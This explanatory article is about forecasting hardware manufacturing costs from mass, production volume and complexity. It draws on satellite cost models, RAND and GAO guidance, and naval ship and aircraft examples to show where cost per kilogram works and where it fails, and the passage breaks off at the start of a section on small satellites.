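# Forecasting hardware manufacturing costs from mass, complexity and production experience

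## What a hardware cost forecast predicts

Hardware cost forecasting estimates what a physical product will cost before anyone has built it, or built it in large numbers. Governments use it to set budgets for aircraft and satellites, manufacturers to decide whether a product can make money, and investors to judge whether a new kind of machine will ever be cheap. The US Department of Defense alone has about 1,500 government analysts working on such estimates, according to the *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025) from its Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE).

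Outside that profession, and often inside it, people rely on two shortcuts. One multiplies the new product's mass by a price per kilogram taken from another product. The other starts from today's cost and assumes it will fall along a curve as cumulative output grows. The curve is the older of the two. In *The Dangers of Parametrics*, the NASA cost analyst Prince traces statistical cost modelling back to work on aircraft production in the Second World War, and dates the first commercial general-purpose cost model to 1975. Forecasters now apply both shortcuts to machines with very little production history, including humanoid robots and data centres in orbit.

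### Cost and price

The cost of a product is what its maker spends on it. The price is what a buyer pays, and the difference is the seller's margin. A supplier's price is a cost to the firm that buys from it, as when a pump maker buys a motor.

Makers rarely publish their costs, so forecasters often have only prices to work with, and prices can change a lot even when costs don't. The American steelmaker Nucor makes steel from scrap. Pham (2026) reports in *Nucor (NUE) Q3 2026 Earnings* that the average selling price at Nucor's mills rose by $195 a ton in a year, to $1,233, while the cost of scrap rose by only $30 a ton, to $421. Scrap is not their only cost, but the mills' pre-tax earnings also rose, from $793 million to $1,788 million on 12% more tons. A forecaster who used the selling price as a stand-in for cost would have concluded that steel had become 19% more expensive to make, when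 most of that increase was margin.

### Costs that recur and costs that do not

Suppose a firm wants to make a 4 kg garden pump (every number in this example is invented). Before it sells any, it spends $150,000 on design, $200,000 on moulds and other tooling, and $50,000 on testing the design for safety and durability. This $400,000 is the non-recurring cost, which the firm pays once, however many pumps it makes. The firm also spends $60 on materials, labour and inspection for each pump, and this is the recurring cost.

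Most costs are easy to classify as recurring or non-recurring, with a few exceptions. *Recurring, Nonrecurring, Fixed, and Variable Costs*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), classes the building of prototypes and qualification units as non-recurring, even though they look much like the product. Factory rent fits neither label well, because the firm pays it every month but not once per pump. GAO classes rent as a fixed cost and electricity, which rises with output, as a variable one. Firms spread rent and similar overheads across their products by some rule, and two firms with identical factories can report different costs because their rules differ.

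If the recurring cost stays at $60, the pump's average cost depends heavily on how many the firm makes.

| Pumps made | Non-recurring cost per pump | Recurring cost per pump | Average cost per pump | Non-recurring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,000 | $60 | $4,060 | 99% |
| 1,000 | $400 | $60 | $460 | 87% |
| 10,000 | $40 | $60 | $100 | 40% |
| 100,000 | $4 | $60 | $64 | 6% |

From here on, unit cost means what it costs the maker to produce one more finished item. For the pump, this is $60 in every row. Programme cost is the total cost of the project, which is $1 million for 10,000 pumps. The two figures serve different decisions. A firm that already has its moulds should accept an extra order at $70 a pump, since each one brings in $10 more than it costs. A firm still deciding whether to start needs the programme cost. At a price of $90, it earns $30 per pump over unit cost, so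 it must sell about 13,300 pumps to recover its $400,000.

Published cost figures do not always make clear which measure they use. CAPE lists several measures in daily use that all sound like unit cost. Average procurement unit cost excludes development, while program acquisition unit cost includes it and divides the total by development units as well as production ones. The US Army's average unit manufacturing cost includes overhead and the contractors' profit, so by the definitions above it is closer to a price. A forecaster who uses average procurement unit cost for one aircraft and program acquisition unit cost for another introduces an error into the data behind the forecast.

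### Cost per kilogram

Cost per kilogram is the unit cost of a product divided by its mass. The pump comes out at $15 per kilogram. (At 1,000 units the average cost, with design and tooling included, would give $115 per kilogram for exactly the same object, which is one reason to ask where such a figure came from.)

The linear mass model turns that ratio into a forecast:

cost = mass × a fixed cost per kilogram

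A 6 kg pump should then cost $90, and a 1 kg pump $15. In this model, cost is strictly proportional to mass, so a product with no mass would cost nothing. Real products usually have some costs that depend little on size. If $20 of the 4 kg pump's $60 went on a switch, seals and a final test that any pump needs, and the other $40 on material and machining at $10 per kilogram, the 6 kg pump would cost $80 and the 1 kg pump $30, twice the linear forecast. CAPE advises analysts to be wary of forcing such a line through zero, since the cost at zero mass may represent overhead or an initial investment. Equations fitted to past products can also let cost rise more slowly than mass.

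These errors are modest if the cost per kilogram comes from a similar pump, but much larger if it comes from another kind of product, as a comparison of a few ordinary goods shows. In *H-beam prices in local Chinese market*, the trade reporter Gao (2026) gives an average of $496 a tonne, including 13% sales tax, for the rolled steel beams used in building frames. Nucor's accounts give two American averages, one for steel as it leaves the mill and one for products such as joists, decking and tubing. Kelley Blue Book's *Average New-Vehicle Prices Top $51,000, Reach Record High in October* (2026) gives the price of a new car in the US, and EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator, gives its average mass for model year 2024. AirInsight reports an undated valuation by the consultancy IBA of about $58 million for an Airbus A321neo, a single-aisle airliner. Its empty mass of 50 tonnes is a round-number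 assumption.

| Product | Price | Mass | Price per kilogram | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel H-beams, China | $496 | 1,000 kg | $0.50 | Gao |
| Steel from the mill, US | $1,233 | 907 kg (one short ton) | $1.36 | Pham |
| Steel joists, decking, tubing and similar, US | $2,576 | 907 kg (one short ton) | $2.84 | Pham |
| New car or light truck, US | $51,109 | 1,975 kg | $26 | Kelley Blue Book; EPA |
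| Airbus A321neo | about $58 million | about 50,000 kg | about $1,160 | AirInsight |

The price per kilogram rises by a factor of more than 2,000 from the beam to the airliner. These prices include profit margins, but margins cannot explain much of the spread. Even if half the airliner's price were profit, a kilogram of it would still cost over a thousand times as much as a kilogram of beam. Raw material does not explain the spread either. Much of a car is steel, yet a kilogram of car sells for about 19 times as much as a kilogram of mill steel. Most of what the buyer pays for is the work done on the metal after it leaves the mill and the parts that are not steel.

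A 60 kg machine of some new kind should sell for about $1,550 at the car's price per kilogram and about $70,000 at the airliner's. The difference depends entirely on which family the forecaster thinks the machine belongs to. Within a family, the price per kilogram can be fairly steady. IBA values a new Boeing 737 MAX 8, a close competitor of the A321neo, at about $45 million. If its empty mass is about 45 tonnes, that is $1,000 per kilogram, within 15% of the Airbus figure.

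A price per kilogram also needs a date. In the year to June 2026, the price of fabricated structural steel in the UK rose 17.7%, while construction materials as a whole rose 6.0% and cement fell 4.5%, according to Department for Business and Trade figures reported in EU Transition Pathways' *UK construction materials prices rise structural steel records sharpest increase*. Adjusting an old steel price for general inflation would therefore miss most of the change. CAPE calls a change in the economy-wide price level "inflation" and a change in the price of particular goods "escalation".

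Even the mass takes some care. A "ton" of American steel is 907 kg, but American mills buy their scrap by the gross ton of 1,016 kg. Cars have at least four official weights, as Jalopnik's *Here's How Much The Average Car Weighs These Days* points out, and an airliner fully loaded for take-off weighs roughly twice what it weighs empty, which would halve its price per kilogram. None of this matters much when the gap between families is a factor of 40. It matters a good deal when someone quotes a forecast to two significant figures. (The car figure, by contrast, is robust: swapping in the EPA's preliminary average for model year 2025, 4,441 lb instead of 4,354, moves it by 2%.)

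### What a forecast has to answer

A hardware cost forecast must estimate what a product costs now, how that cost changes if the design changes, and how it changes as the maker produces more. For the pump, the firm might want to know whether $60 is right, what a pump with twice the flow would cost, and what it will pay per pump once it has made 100,000. With the linear mass model, the firm can estimate the current cost using data from another product, and the effect of a design change if that change alters the pump's mass. The model doesn't predict how the cost changes as the firm makes more pumps.

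For that, forecasters use the experience curve, or Wright's law: the pattern in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all the units made so far. The learning rate is that percentage. At a learning rate of 10%, a pump that costs $60 when the firm has made 10,000 of them will cost $54 at 20,000 and $48.60 at 40,000. (Defence analysts often quote the part that remains instead, so their "90% slope" is a 10% learning rate.)

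The answers depend on one another. A learning rate describes only how fast cost falls from its starting point, so if the starting cost is too low by half, every later point on the curve is too low by half as well. Mixing up recurring and non-recurring cost causes an error that is harder to notice. GAO holds that learning applies only to recurring cost, because improvement comes from repeating the same work. The pump's average cost falls from $100 at 10,000 units to $64 at 100,000 only because the firm spreads its tooling bill over more pumps. An experience curve fitted to those two points would still give a believable learning rate of about 13%. Extending that curve for another few doublings would predict an average cost below $60, which the firm can't reach unless the pumps themselves become cheaper to build.

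### Why forecasters reach for mass

Cost per kilogram varies widely, but people still use it, partly because a project needs its first cost estimate long before it has drawings, suppliers or a parts list. A target mass is often among the few numbers the designers have settled by then, particularly for anything that has to fly or walk. GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods* describes the usual procedure at that stage, which is to take the actual cost of a similar earlier product and adjust it for differences in size, performance, technology or complexity. Size is the easiest of these to quantify.

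Mass also means the same thing for a beam as for a satellite, so it allows comparisons between products that share no other specification. Engineers who disagree about a product's mass can weigh it, but they have no similar way to settle whether a design is 43% new or 64% new. Prince found that mass alone explained about 52% of the variation in cost across 65 examples of one spacecraft subsystem. Adding an analyst's rating of how new each design was raised the share to 92%, but Prince got almost the same fit after putting different values on the rating scale. Prince concluded that such ratings mostly model the noise.

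Mass can help predict cost without causing it. Cost analysts call any property they use to predict cost, such as mass, power or part count, a "cost driver". Prince would like to abolish the term, arguing that most of these properties do not cause cost. Heavier spacecraft tend to cost more because there is usually more in them. An engineer who makes a heavy design lighter with exotic materials or smaller electronics may well make it more expensive, but a forecast based on mass would predict a lower cost.

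## How cost is estimated from mass

A cost analyst with data on several past products can replace the fixed cost per kilogram with an equation fitted to all of them. An equation that predicts cost from one or more cost drivers is called a cost estimating relationship (CER). GAO counts a dollars-per-pound figure as one of the simplest CERs. An analyst can calculate that figure from a single earlier product, but can't tell from one product how cost changes with size. In GAO's example, a jet engine with 12,000 pounds of thrust costs $5.2 million. If cost were proportional to thrust, an engine with 16,000 pounds of thrust would cost $6.9 million, but GAO warns that an analyst needs a compelling engineering reason to assume proportionality.

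### From past products to an equation

The analyst first collects the costs and specifications of finished products, then normalises the data so that the products can be compared. This means converting every cost to one year's money, separating recurring from non-recurring cost, and checking that each record covers the same work. In *The Space Between Us*, Truskin and Wekluk (2023) assembled more than 225 published estimating methods, most of them CERs, from US space agencies and found many inconsistencies that could cause errors. NASA prefers mass in kilograms, while the US Space Force and the agency that runs American spy satellites use pounds. Some equations predict the cost of the first unit, and others the average over many units. Some groups had switched between entering the share of new design as a fraction and as a percentage.

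The analyst then chooses the cost drivers. A useful driver has a plausible link to cost and a value known early enough to use in the estimate. If two drivers rise and fall together, including both adds little information.

Next comes the shape of the equation. Two shapes cover most uses of mass:

cost = a + b × mass

cost = a × mass^b

In the straight line, *a* is the cost that does not depend on mass and *b* is the cost of each extra kilogram. In the power law, *a* sets the overall level of cost and *b*, the mass exponent, sets how fast cost rises with mass. The linear mass model is the straight line with *a* = 0, or equivalently the power law with *b* = 1. Smart (2017) describes power laws as a standard assumption in CERs for spacecraft and launch vehicles.

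Finally, the analyst chooses the values of *a* and *b* that make the equation's errors as small as possible, and reports how large the remaining errors are. A common measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in cost that the equation explains. R-squared can depend heavily on a few products. Book, Broder and Feldman (2020) use an example set of 19 programmes, each with a unit cost and one driver such as weight or power. One programme has a driver value of 218 and a unit cost of about 139,000, while two others with values near 180 cost about 6,000 and 7,000. A straight line fitted to all 19 by ordinary least squares explains about 10% of the variation. Without that one programme, the line explains about 48% and is more than 50% steeper. Dropping the point is reasonable if it is an accounting error or a different kind of product. Otherwise, it is evidence of how far costs can stray from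 the line, and an analyst who drops it will understate the error.

### The arithmetic of the mass exponent

Suppose a 100 kg machine costs $1 million, or $10,000 per kilogram, and costs within its family scale with mass to the power of 0.7. The table compares the costs of machines of other masses with a forecast that assumes $10,000 per kilogram throughout.

| Mass | Cost when b = 0.7 | Cost per kilogram | Linear forecast | Forecast ÷ cost |
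|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | $0.20 million | $19,950 | $0.10 million | 0.50 |
| 50 kg | $0.62 million | $12,310 | $0.50 million | 0.81 |
| 100 kg | $1.00 million | $10,000 | $1.00 million | 1.00 |
| 200 kg | $1.62 million | $8,120 | $2.00 million | 1.23 |
| 1,000 kg | $5.01 million | $5,010 | $10.00 million | 2.00 |

With an exponent of 0.7, doubling the mass raises cost by about 62% (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62). Over a tenfold change in mass, a forecast that assumes cost is proportional to mass is wrong by a factor of about two. It is too high when scaling up from a small product and too low when scaling down from a large one.

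The linear forecast is off by a factor of (mass ratio)^(1 − b). With an exponent b of 0.9, a tenfold increase in mass produces an overestimate of only 26%. With an exponent of 0.5, the same increase makes the forecast more than three times too high. At 0.7, the overestimate reaches 30% when mass increases by a factor of about 2.4, and an error of that size is within the ordinary scatter of many cost models.

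Over a short range of masses, a straight line with a fixed cost gives nearly the same estimates as a power law. The 4 kg garden pump had a fixed cost of $20 plus $10 per kilogram. At that size, 1% more mass adds about 0.67% to the cost, as it would in a power law with an exponent of 0.67. For a 6 kg pump, the straight line gives $80 and the matching power law about $79, a difference too small to detect in real data. For a 40 kg pump, the straight line gives $420 and the power law $278. An analyst with data only on small pumps has no statistical way to choose between those two figures.

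### Why the exponent is usually below one

The best-known exponent comes from chemical plants. Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* (2000) gives the usual formula, in which the ratio of two plants' costs equals the ratio of their throughputs raised to a power, typically between 0.6 and 0.75. Engineers call this the six-tenths rule. At those exponents, a plant with twice the throughput costs 52% to 68% more.

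Part of the explanation is geometric. Chemical Engineering's *why big always wins examining economies of scale* points out that manufacturers form most vessels from flat material, while a vessel's useful capacity is the volume inside. A spherical tank of twice the diameter has four times the surface area and holds eight times as much. If cost is proportional to surface area, it rises as the two-thirds power of capacity.

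That argument applies to capacity, not mass. If the wall stays the same thickness, the bigger tank also weighs four times as much, so its cost per kilogram is unchanged. A mass exponent below one needs some other cause, such as costs that barely grow with size, like those of the garden pump's switch and final test.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering* recommends splitting a total cost into its main components, working out how each should scale, and combining the results. Process Engineering derives a plant's exponent in a similar way, as a cost-weighted average of the exponents of its equipment. The same method works for mass. A hypothetical machine might have half its cost in structure that scales in proportion to mass, 30% in motors with an exponent of 0.6, and 20% in electronics and testing that don't change with mass. Its exponent would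 be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.68. This figure holds only near the starting size, because in a much larger version the structure would account for more of the total and the exponent would rise towards one.

Forecasters also borrow exponents without fitting them. *Scaling laws for multi-object spectrographs* (2026), on astronomical instruments that split the light of many objects at once, applies the six-tenths rule directly to mass. It cites exponents of about 0.6 for simple fabricated hardware and 0.6 to 1.0 for complex electromechanical assemblies. Few builders of such instruments publish their costs, so the paper tests its conclusions across the whole range instead of choosing one exponent. This is sensible because a tenfold increase in mass raises cost about fourfold with an exponent of 0.6 and tenfold with an exponent of 1.0.

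### Errors in dollars and errors in per cent

An analyst fitting a CER must also decide how to express its errors. They can be amounts of money, as in an additive-error model (true cost = estimate + error), or ratios, as in a multiplicative-error model (true cost = estimate × error).

The choice between measuring errors in dollars and in per cent matters most when costs span a wide range. Suppose the data include a $500 million satellite and a $5 million one, and a trial equation misses the first by 10% and the second by 100%, or by $50 million and $5 million. Ordinary least squares adds up the squares of the dollar misses, so the expensive satellite's miss counts 100 times as much, and fitting will reduce it even if the equation becomes less accurate for cheap satellites. If the misses are squared in per cent instead, the cheap satellite's miss counts 100 times as much. Mahr, Tu and Gupta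 (2020), in *Development of the Small Satellite Cost Model 2019 (SSCM19)*, recommend multiplicative error when costs vary by a factor of ten or more, because larger projects tend to have larger misses in dollars.

Analysts can get different cost estimates from the same data, depending on how they fit it. Suppose two satellites of equal mass cost $50 million and $150 million. A traditional method takes the logarithm of every mass and cost, which turns a power law into a straight line, and fits the line by ordinary least squares. At that mass, its estimate would be the geometric mean, about $87 million, although the average cost is $100 million. *Significant Reasons to Eschew Log-Log OLS Regression when Deriving Estimating Relationships* (Book, 2012) lists this bias, which usually makes estimates too low, among five drawbacks of the method. Another is that it forces any fixed cost to zero.

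Minimising the squared percentage errors directly has the opposite problem. Each error is a percentage of the estimate, so raising the estimate shrinks the percentage overruns, and the method gives $125 million for the two satellites. Mahr and colleagues therefore require the percentage errors to average zero, which brings the estimate back to $100 million but increases the standard error.

### The Small Satellite Cost Model

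Mahr and colleagues work at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation that has studied small satellites since the late 1980s. The corporation built its Small Satellite Cost Model in the mid-1990s because models based on large satellites overestimated the cost of small ones. The model covers satellites of up to 1,000 kg. The 2019 version, SSCM19, is still the latest listed on the corporation's *Small Satellite Cost Model* web page.

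SSCM19 estimates the cost of the satellite's bus, which is everything except the payload, which carries out the mission. It uses separate equations for attitude control (keeping the satellite pointed the right way), propulsion, power, telemetry, data handling, structure and thermal control. It gives recurring and non-recurring costs for each, plus the cost of management, integration and testing.

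The developers searched more than 200 technical parameters for the best predictors of each subsystem's cost. For the power subsystem, they considered electrical power at the start of the satellite's life. They did not want to combine it with power at the end of life, because the two are so closely related that using both would add little information. They also considered parameters from outside each subsystem, such as the mass of the whole fuelled satellite as a predictor of attitude-control cost. This makes physical sense because a heavier satellite is harder to turn.

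The developers separated the data for fundamentally different designs. Some satellites keep steady by spinning, while others control their orientation on all three axes, and the two approaches can have different cost drivers. Satellites of 100 kg or less also followed a different trend from heavier ones. The developers noticed this early on but didn't have enough data to give the lighter group its own equations until 2005.

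They tried straight lines and curves, with one driver and with several. The more complex non-linear equations have usually given the best results throughout the model's history, and did so again in 2019, judged on simplicity and physical meaning as well as accuracy.

For each equation, the developers aimed for a standard error of 30% or less and an R-squared of at least 0.70. The standard error is roughly the typical percentage error, adjusted for the number of coefficients in the equation. For a subsystem estimated at $10 million, a 30% standard error gives a range of $7 million to $13 million. If the errors followed a bell curve, about a third of actual costs would fall outside that range. The targets are guidelines, and the equations for some subsystems miss one or both.

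Errors on a new satellite will probably be larger than the standard error, which measures how well an equation matches the satellites used to build it. With more than 200 parameters to search, a few are likely to match past costs by luck, so the developers had good reason to insist on simple equations that make physical sense. The standard error also applies only within the range of the data. If an equation is based on subsystems of 5 to 50 kg, Mahr and colleagues would trust it more at 55 kg than at 80 kg. The trend may continue for a while beyond the range. An early version of the model gave decent estimates for NEAR, an asteroid probe that lay outside the data in several respects. But the developers looked for and didn't find a way to calculate how much the error should grow outside the range. The software warns about out-of-range inputs and leaves the decision to the user.

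Adding up the subsystem estimates can reduce the percentage error, because some will be too high and others too low. If seven subsystems of equal cost each had an independent 30% error, the error on the total would be about 11%. If the same problem raised all seven costs together, the error on the total would still be 30%. The model therefore includes correlations between the subsystems' errors. Users can also widen the range for a subsystem with new technology. Mahr and colleagues cite twelve major NASA projects, all started after 1977, whose costs grew by 77% on average.

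### RAND's crosschecks

Many estimates involve much less work than that. *Guidelines and Metrics for Assessing Space System Cost Estimates* (Fox, Brancato and Alkire, 2008), from the US research organisation RAND, is for Air Force analysts who have to review someone else's estimate quickly. It contains 140 "crosschecks", which are averages of recurring cost, cost per pound, cost per watt and similar ratios from past programmes. Each has a 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next product's cost nine times out of ten. The intervals assume that costs follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of expensive products.

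RAND works through the example of a communications satellite's electrical power subsystem, which weighs 800 pounds (363 kg) and supplies 3,500 watts. The costs are in millions of year-2000 dollars.

| Basis of the estimate | Average | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of such subsystems | 10.0 | 2.4 | 27.2 | 11 |
| Cost per pound | 10.7 | 3.4 | 24.2 | 7 |
| Cost per watt | 15.6 | 2.3 | 48.7 | 21 |
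| Cost per watt, 1,000–5,000 watts only | 18.6 | 4.1 | 54.3 | 13 |

Cost per pound gives the narrowest interval, and RAND picks it as the most relevant of the four. Mass does better here than watts, even though the purpose of a power subsystem is to supply watts. Still, the top of the interval is seven times the bottom. Under the same assumption about the distribution, a CER with a 30% standard error would have a 90% interval whose top is about 2.6 times its bottom, before allowing for errors in the fitted equation. RAND prefers fitted CERs when the analyst has the time and data for them.

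Mass was less useful for estimating the cost of whole spacecraft. RAND grouped 40 space programmes by mission, such as communications or navigation, and found that first-unit cost varied less within a group than cost per pound did, so dividing by weight made the group averages less useful. This could happen if cost rises with weight raised to a power well below one, because dividing by the full weight would then overcorrect for size. For satellite structures, RAND got more consistent averages after sorting them by weight, and the larger structures showed the expected economies of scale.

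### How well mass predicts cost within a family

Mass is still central to cost models for space hardware. It is an important input to all three models NASA uses to estimate the development cost of crewed systems, according to *Estimating the Life Cycle Cost of Space Systems*. A 2026 design study of onboard computing, *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control*, uses an extended version of the Small Satellite Cost Model and finds that power and mass dominate the satellite's cost.

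How well mass predicts cost depends on which products are in the data. *Scenarios of future annual carbon footprints of astronomical research infrastructures* (2024) fitted one power law to the costs of many different space missions. The exponent was 0.96, so a linear model would differ from the curve by only about 10% over a tenfold change in mass. But the costs of individual missions differed from the curve by 84% on average. A cost per kilogram can therefore be inaccurate even when the exponent is near one. In this case, almost all of the error came from cost differences between missions of similar mass.

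Gerberich and Oleson, in *Estimation Model of Spacecraft Parameters and Cost*, got much less scatter in their results by sorting spacecraft into families. They compared the cost per kilogram of bus for uncrewed missions designed by a team at NASA's Glenn Research Center with that of missions that had flown. The figures below are averages and standard deviations in thousands of 2010 dollars per kilogram. They include development, so they are closer to programme cost than to unit cost.

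| Type of spacecraft | Glenn designs | Flown missions |
|---|---|---|
| Radioisotope power | 708 ± 100 | 1,048 ± 93 |
| Solar power, chemical propulsion | 583 ± 110 | 614 ± 218 |
| Solar power, electric propulsion | 364 ± 67 | 359 ± 43 |

The Glenn team estimated the costs of its designs partly from mass, so the correlation between mass and cost in those designs is little evidence that mass predicts cost. The flown missions are a better test. For both kinds of solar-powered spacecraft, the average design came within about 5% of the average flown mission. For radioisotope power, which uses heat from decaying radioactive material, the designs were about a third too low. Gerberich and Oleson suspect that the designs left out the cost of power sources supplied by the government. The samples are small, with three flown missions each for radioisotope power and electric propulsion, and the flown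 solar-chemical missions varied a lot. Still, a forecaster who knew a spacecraft's family would have done far better than one who used a single figure for all spacecraft, because the averages for flown missions differ between families by a factor of almost three.

Published equations can also give different estimates for the same product. Truskin and Wekluk applied four agencies' methods to one imaginary communications satellite, and the estimates for its bus differed by almost 100%. For single subsystems, some estimates were double the four-agency average and others were a quarter of it. *Comparative Analysis of NASA Cost Estimation Methods* (Holly, 2024) estimated the cost of a past interplanetary mission with different NASA-approved tools. For the instruments, the component-level tools gave about twice the cost that the subsystem-level tools did. For the spacecraft, the subsystem-level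 estimate was about 2.5 times the component-level one. Neither study compared its estimates with actual costs, so neither shows which model is right.

Mass can be most useful as a check on optimistic cost estimates. According to GAO, the US Air Force office in charge of AEHF, a new military communications satellite, estimated in 2004 that the programme would cost about $6 billion. The office assumed AEHF would have ten times the capacity of its predecessor, Milstar, at half the cost and weight. An independent Pentagon group considered weight the best predictor of cost for this kind of satellite. In its records, past designers had cut weight or raised data capacity, but never both at once. The group estimated $8.7 billion. By then, according to the contractor's own data, the satellite's weight had more than doubled since the programme began, with most of the growth in the payload, the more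 expensive part.

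## When mass stops predicting cost

The Pentagon's analysts could rely on weight for AEHF because most of the extra weight was payload, which is expensive. Mass was a proxy for the material, labour and bought equipment that a manufacturer pays for, and it predicts cost as long as it rises and falls with them. The prediction fails if the equipment changes but the mass doesn't, or if the mass changes but the work doesn't.

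The US Navy's Ticonderoga cruisers share many hull and mechanical systems with its earlier Spruance destroyers but carry more complex combat systems. *Density as a Cost-driver in Naval Submarine Design and Procurement* (Grant, 2008) quotes congressional testimony that the first Ticonderoga cost over 60% more per ton than the first Spruance. Multiplying the cruiser's weight by the destroyer's cost per ton would therefore have given less than two-thirds of the cruiser's actual cost.

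A submarine's total weight can be almost no guide to its contents. To dive, a submarine has to weigh as much as the water it displaces. In most designs the equipment fills the hull before the boat is heavy enough, so the builders add lead. Grant reports that upgrades added an average of 60 pounds a day to the Los Angeles class over 20 years, or about 200 tonnes in total, and that the Navy had to remove lead to compensate. A weight-based estimate assigns the same cost to a tonne of sonar as to a tonne of lead.

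### From "heavier costs more" to "lighter will be cheaper"

People often argue that because heavier members of a product family cost more than lighter ones, a new design that is lighter than the existing ones will be cheaper.

Both premises may well be true, but the conclusion follows only if the new design is lighter for the same reason as the lighter products in the family. Those products are usually lighter because they are smaller and do less.

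Suppose the maker of the 4 kg garden pump wants a 3 kg version. It could design a smaller pump with less flow, which needs less metal and machining. At $20 plus $10 per kilogram, that pump costs $50. Or it could keep the flow and mill a kilogram of metal off the finished casing. The firm still spends $60 making the original pump, plus $10 for 20 minutes of milling on a machine that costs $30 an hour, so this pump costs $70. The equation gives $50 for both because mass is its only input.

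The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ship Acquisition* examined ways for the US Navy to buy cheaper ships, including making them smaller. According to Grant, the reasoning was that the cost of a given type of ship is broadly proportional to its size. The Service added that most of the cheaper designs would also be less capable. The advice is reasonable on that condition, because a smaller ship with fewer systems should cost less.

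Grant objects to cutting size while keeping the same systems. Designers then have to fit the same equipment into less space, which can require custom parts, more design hours and slower installation. RAND's researchers gave a similar warning in their study of ship costs, calling the links between weight and cost "associative and not necessarily causal".

### Paying to remove kilograms

Aircraft designers routinely spend money to save weight, because a lighter airframe leaves more capacity for fuel and payload. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) lists the demand for lower weight among the reasons American military aircraft became more expensive, whereas the linear mass model predicts that lower weight reduces cost.

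It is hard to say how much of the extra cost comes from saving weight, because designers often choose a material for several reasons. The B-2 bomber's composite structure reduced both its weight and its radar signature, according to *Estimating Future Air Dominance* (2018). Better production methods can lower the cost of such materials, but Younossi, Kennedy and Graser thought in *Military Airframe Costs* (2001) that the growing complexity of fighter airframes might cancel this reduction.

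Grant describes a more direct comparison, from about 1987, at the Quonset Point shipyard in Rhode Island. The yard was building decks for two classes of submarine, to two designs that met the same load and shock requirements. Todd Sedler, an engineer, watched the work to find out why the labour estimates for one class were so poor. He saw that labour depended heavily on how easily the welders could reach the joints.

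Sedler divided each deck's weight by the volume it occupied, and its hours of labour by its weight. In Grant's worked example, a 6,000-pound deck occupies 675 cubic feet, a density of 8.9 pounds per cubic foot, and takes 1,200 hours to build, or 0.2 hours per pound. Labour per pound was lowest over a certain range of densities, and decks designed for minimum weight fell outside that range. Such decks tend to have many small, closely fitted pieces, which leave little room to weld. They also use thinner metal, which bends in the heat of welding and then needs straightening.

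These figures are hours per pound, however, so a lighter deck could need more hours per pound and still take fewer hours in total. The comparison shows that a fixed number of hours per pound is a bad assumption, but it doesn't prove that every lighter deck cost more.

*Improving the Parametric Method of Cost Estimating Relationships of Naval Ships* (Lee, 2014) compares whole ships. South Korea's Sejong the Great destroyers have the same type of radar as the US Navy's Arleigh Burke class and similar weapons. The Korean ship is 30 feet longer and displaces about 10,000 long tons fully loaded, against 9,600 for the American one. In 2013 South Korea planned to build three more for about $1.27 billion each, while four recent American ships averaged $1.94 billion.

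Lee thinks the roomier hull makes the Korean ship easier to build. South Korea also has one of the world's largest commercial shipbuilding industries, and the two governments may not count the same items in a ship's cost, so the comparison can't show how much of the 35% gap comes from the extra space. But applying the American ship's cost per ton to the Korean ship would give about $2 billion, which is far too high.

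### Why military aircraft and ships became dearer

RAND's two studies of rising costs, one on aircraft and one on ships, cover several decades of American purchases. *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008) reports that aircraft costs rose by about 7% to 12% a year, or twice the rate of inflation. If inflation accounted for half of each figure, an aircraft would still be 2.7 to 5.2 times as expensive in real terms after 30 years. Aircraft weight did not increase nearly as fast.

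Wages and most materials don't explain it either. The defence reporter Erwin notes that labour costs rose only slightly faster than inflation, and that labour's share of the price fell as manufacturers outsourced more of the work. Prices of materials and equipment rose roughly in line with inflation, except for specialty metals and avionics (the aircraft's electronics). Erwin says RAND also rejected the usual explanation that aircraft cost more because the Pentagon orders fewer of them.

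The remaining factor is what the buyers asked for. In its summary, RAND lists greater stealth, lower weight, and regulations that protect American industry and technology, the environment, and workers' health.

Weight has a larger role in the ship study. Defense Industry Daily's *Why Are US Shipbuilding Costs Rising?* quotes RAND's finding that costs had risen faster than inflation for amphibious ships, surface warships, attack submarines and aircraft carriers. RAND separated economy-driven causes, such as the prices of labour, material and equipment, from customer-driven ones, which follow from the Navy's choices. One customer-driven cause was "characteristic complexity", meaning changes in a ship's basic features that make it harder to build.

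RAND measured characteristic complexity using light ship weight, which excludes fuel, crew and stores, and power density, which is the ship's power generation capacity divided by that weight. Lee reports that characteristic complexity accounted for half of the customer-driven increase. That half combines the effects of weight and power density, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tonnage on cost. The power density of surface ships rose by about 40% between 1970 and 2000, so a ship of unchanged weight would have had about 40% more generating capacity, presumably to run more equipment.

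Costs have continued to rise. An Arleigh Burke destroyer now costs about $2.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2025), compared with Lee's average of $1.94 billion. Some of the increase is inflation, but the current version also has a new, more capable radar.

Lee tested how well weight and power density predicted cost for 16 naval ships, using the cost of the ninth ship of each class in 2014 dollars. Weight alone explained 2.4% of the variation in cost (3.8% after taking logarithms). For cruisers, destroyers and frigates, it explained 78%, but only 34% without the Zumwalt, an unusually heavy and expensive destroyer. An equation with both weight and electric power density explained about 86%, although only 13 of the ships had the necessary electrical data.

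That equation also shows why a fitted slope is a poor guide to what happens when a designer changes the weight. In Lee's result, cost is proportional to

weight^0.63 × (power ÷ weight)^1.05

which is the same as

power^1.05 × weight^−0.42

Whether the equation predicts a higher or lower cost for a heavier ship depends on what the analyst holds constant. If one ship is twice as heavy as another, its predicted cost is about 54% higher when the two have the same power density, but about 25% lower when they have the same total power.

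Neither figure shows how an extra thousand tons of roomy hull would change the cost of a destroyer, because the heavy ships with little power for their size are mostly amphibious and supply ships. These differ from destroyers, even enlarged ones, in much more than weight.

### Small satellites and CubeSats

A weight-based equation can also fail when forecasters don't treat it as causal. They may extrapolate to products lighter or heavier than any in the data, or apply the equation to products made with different technology, whose masses may be well within the data's range.

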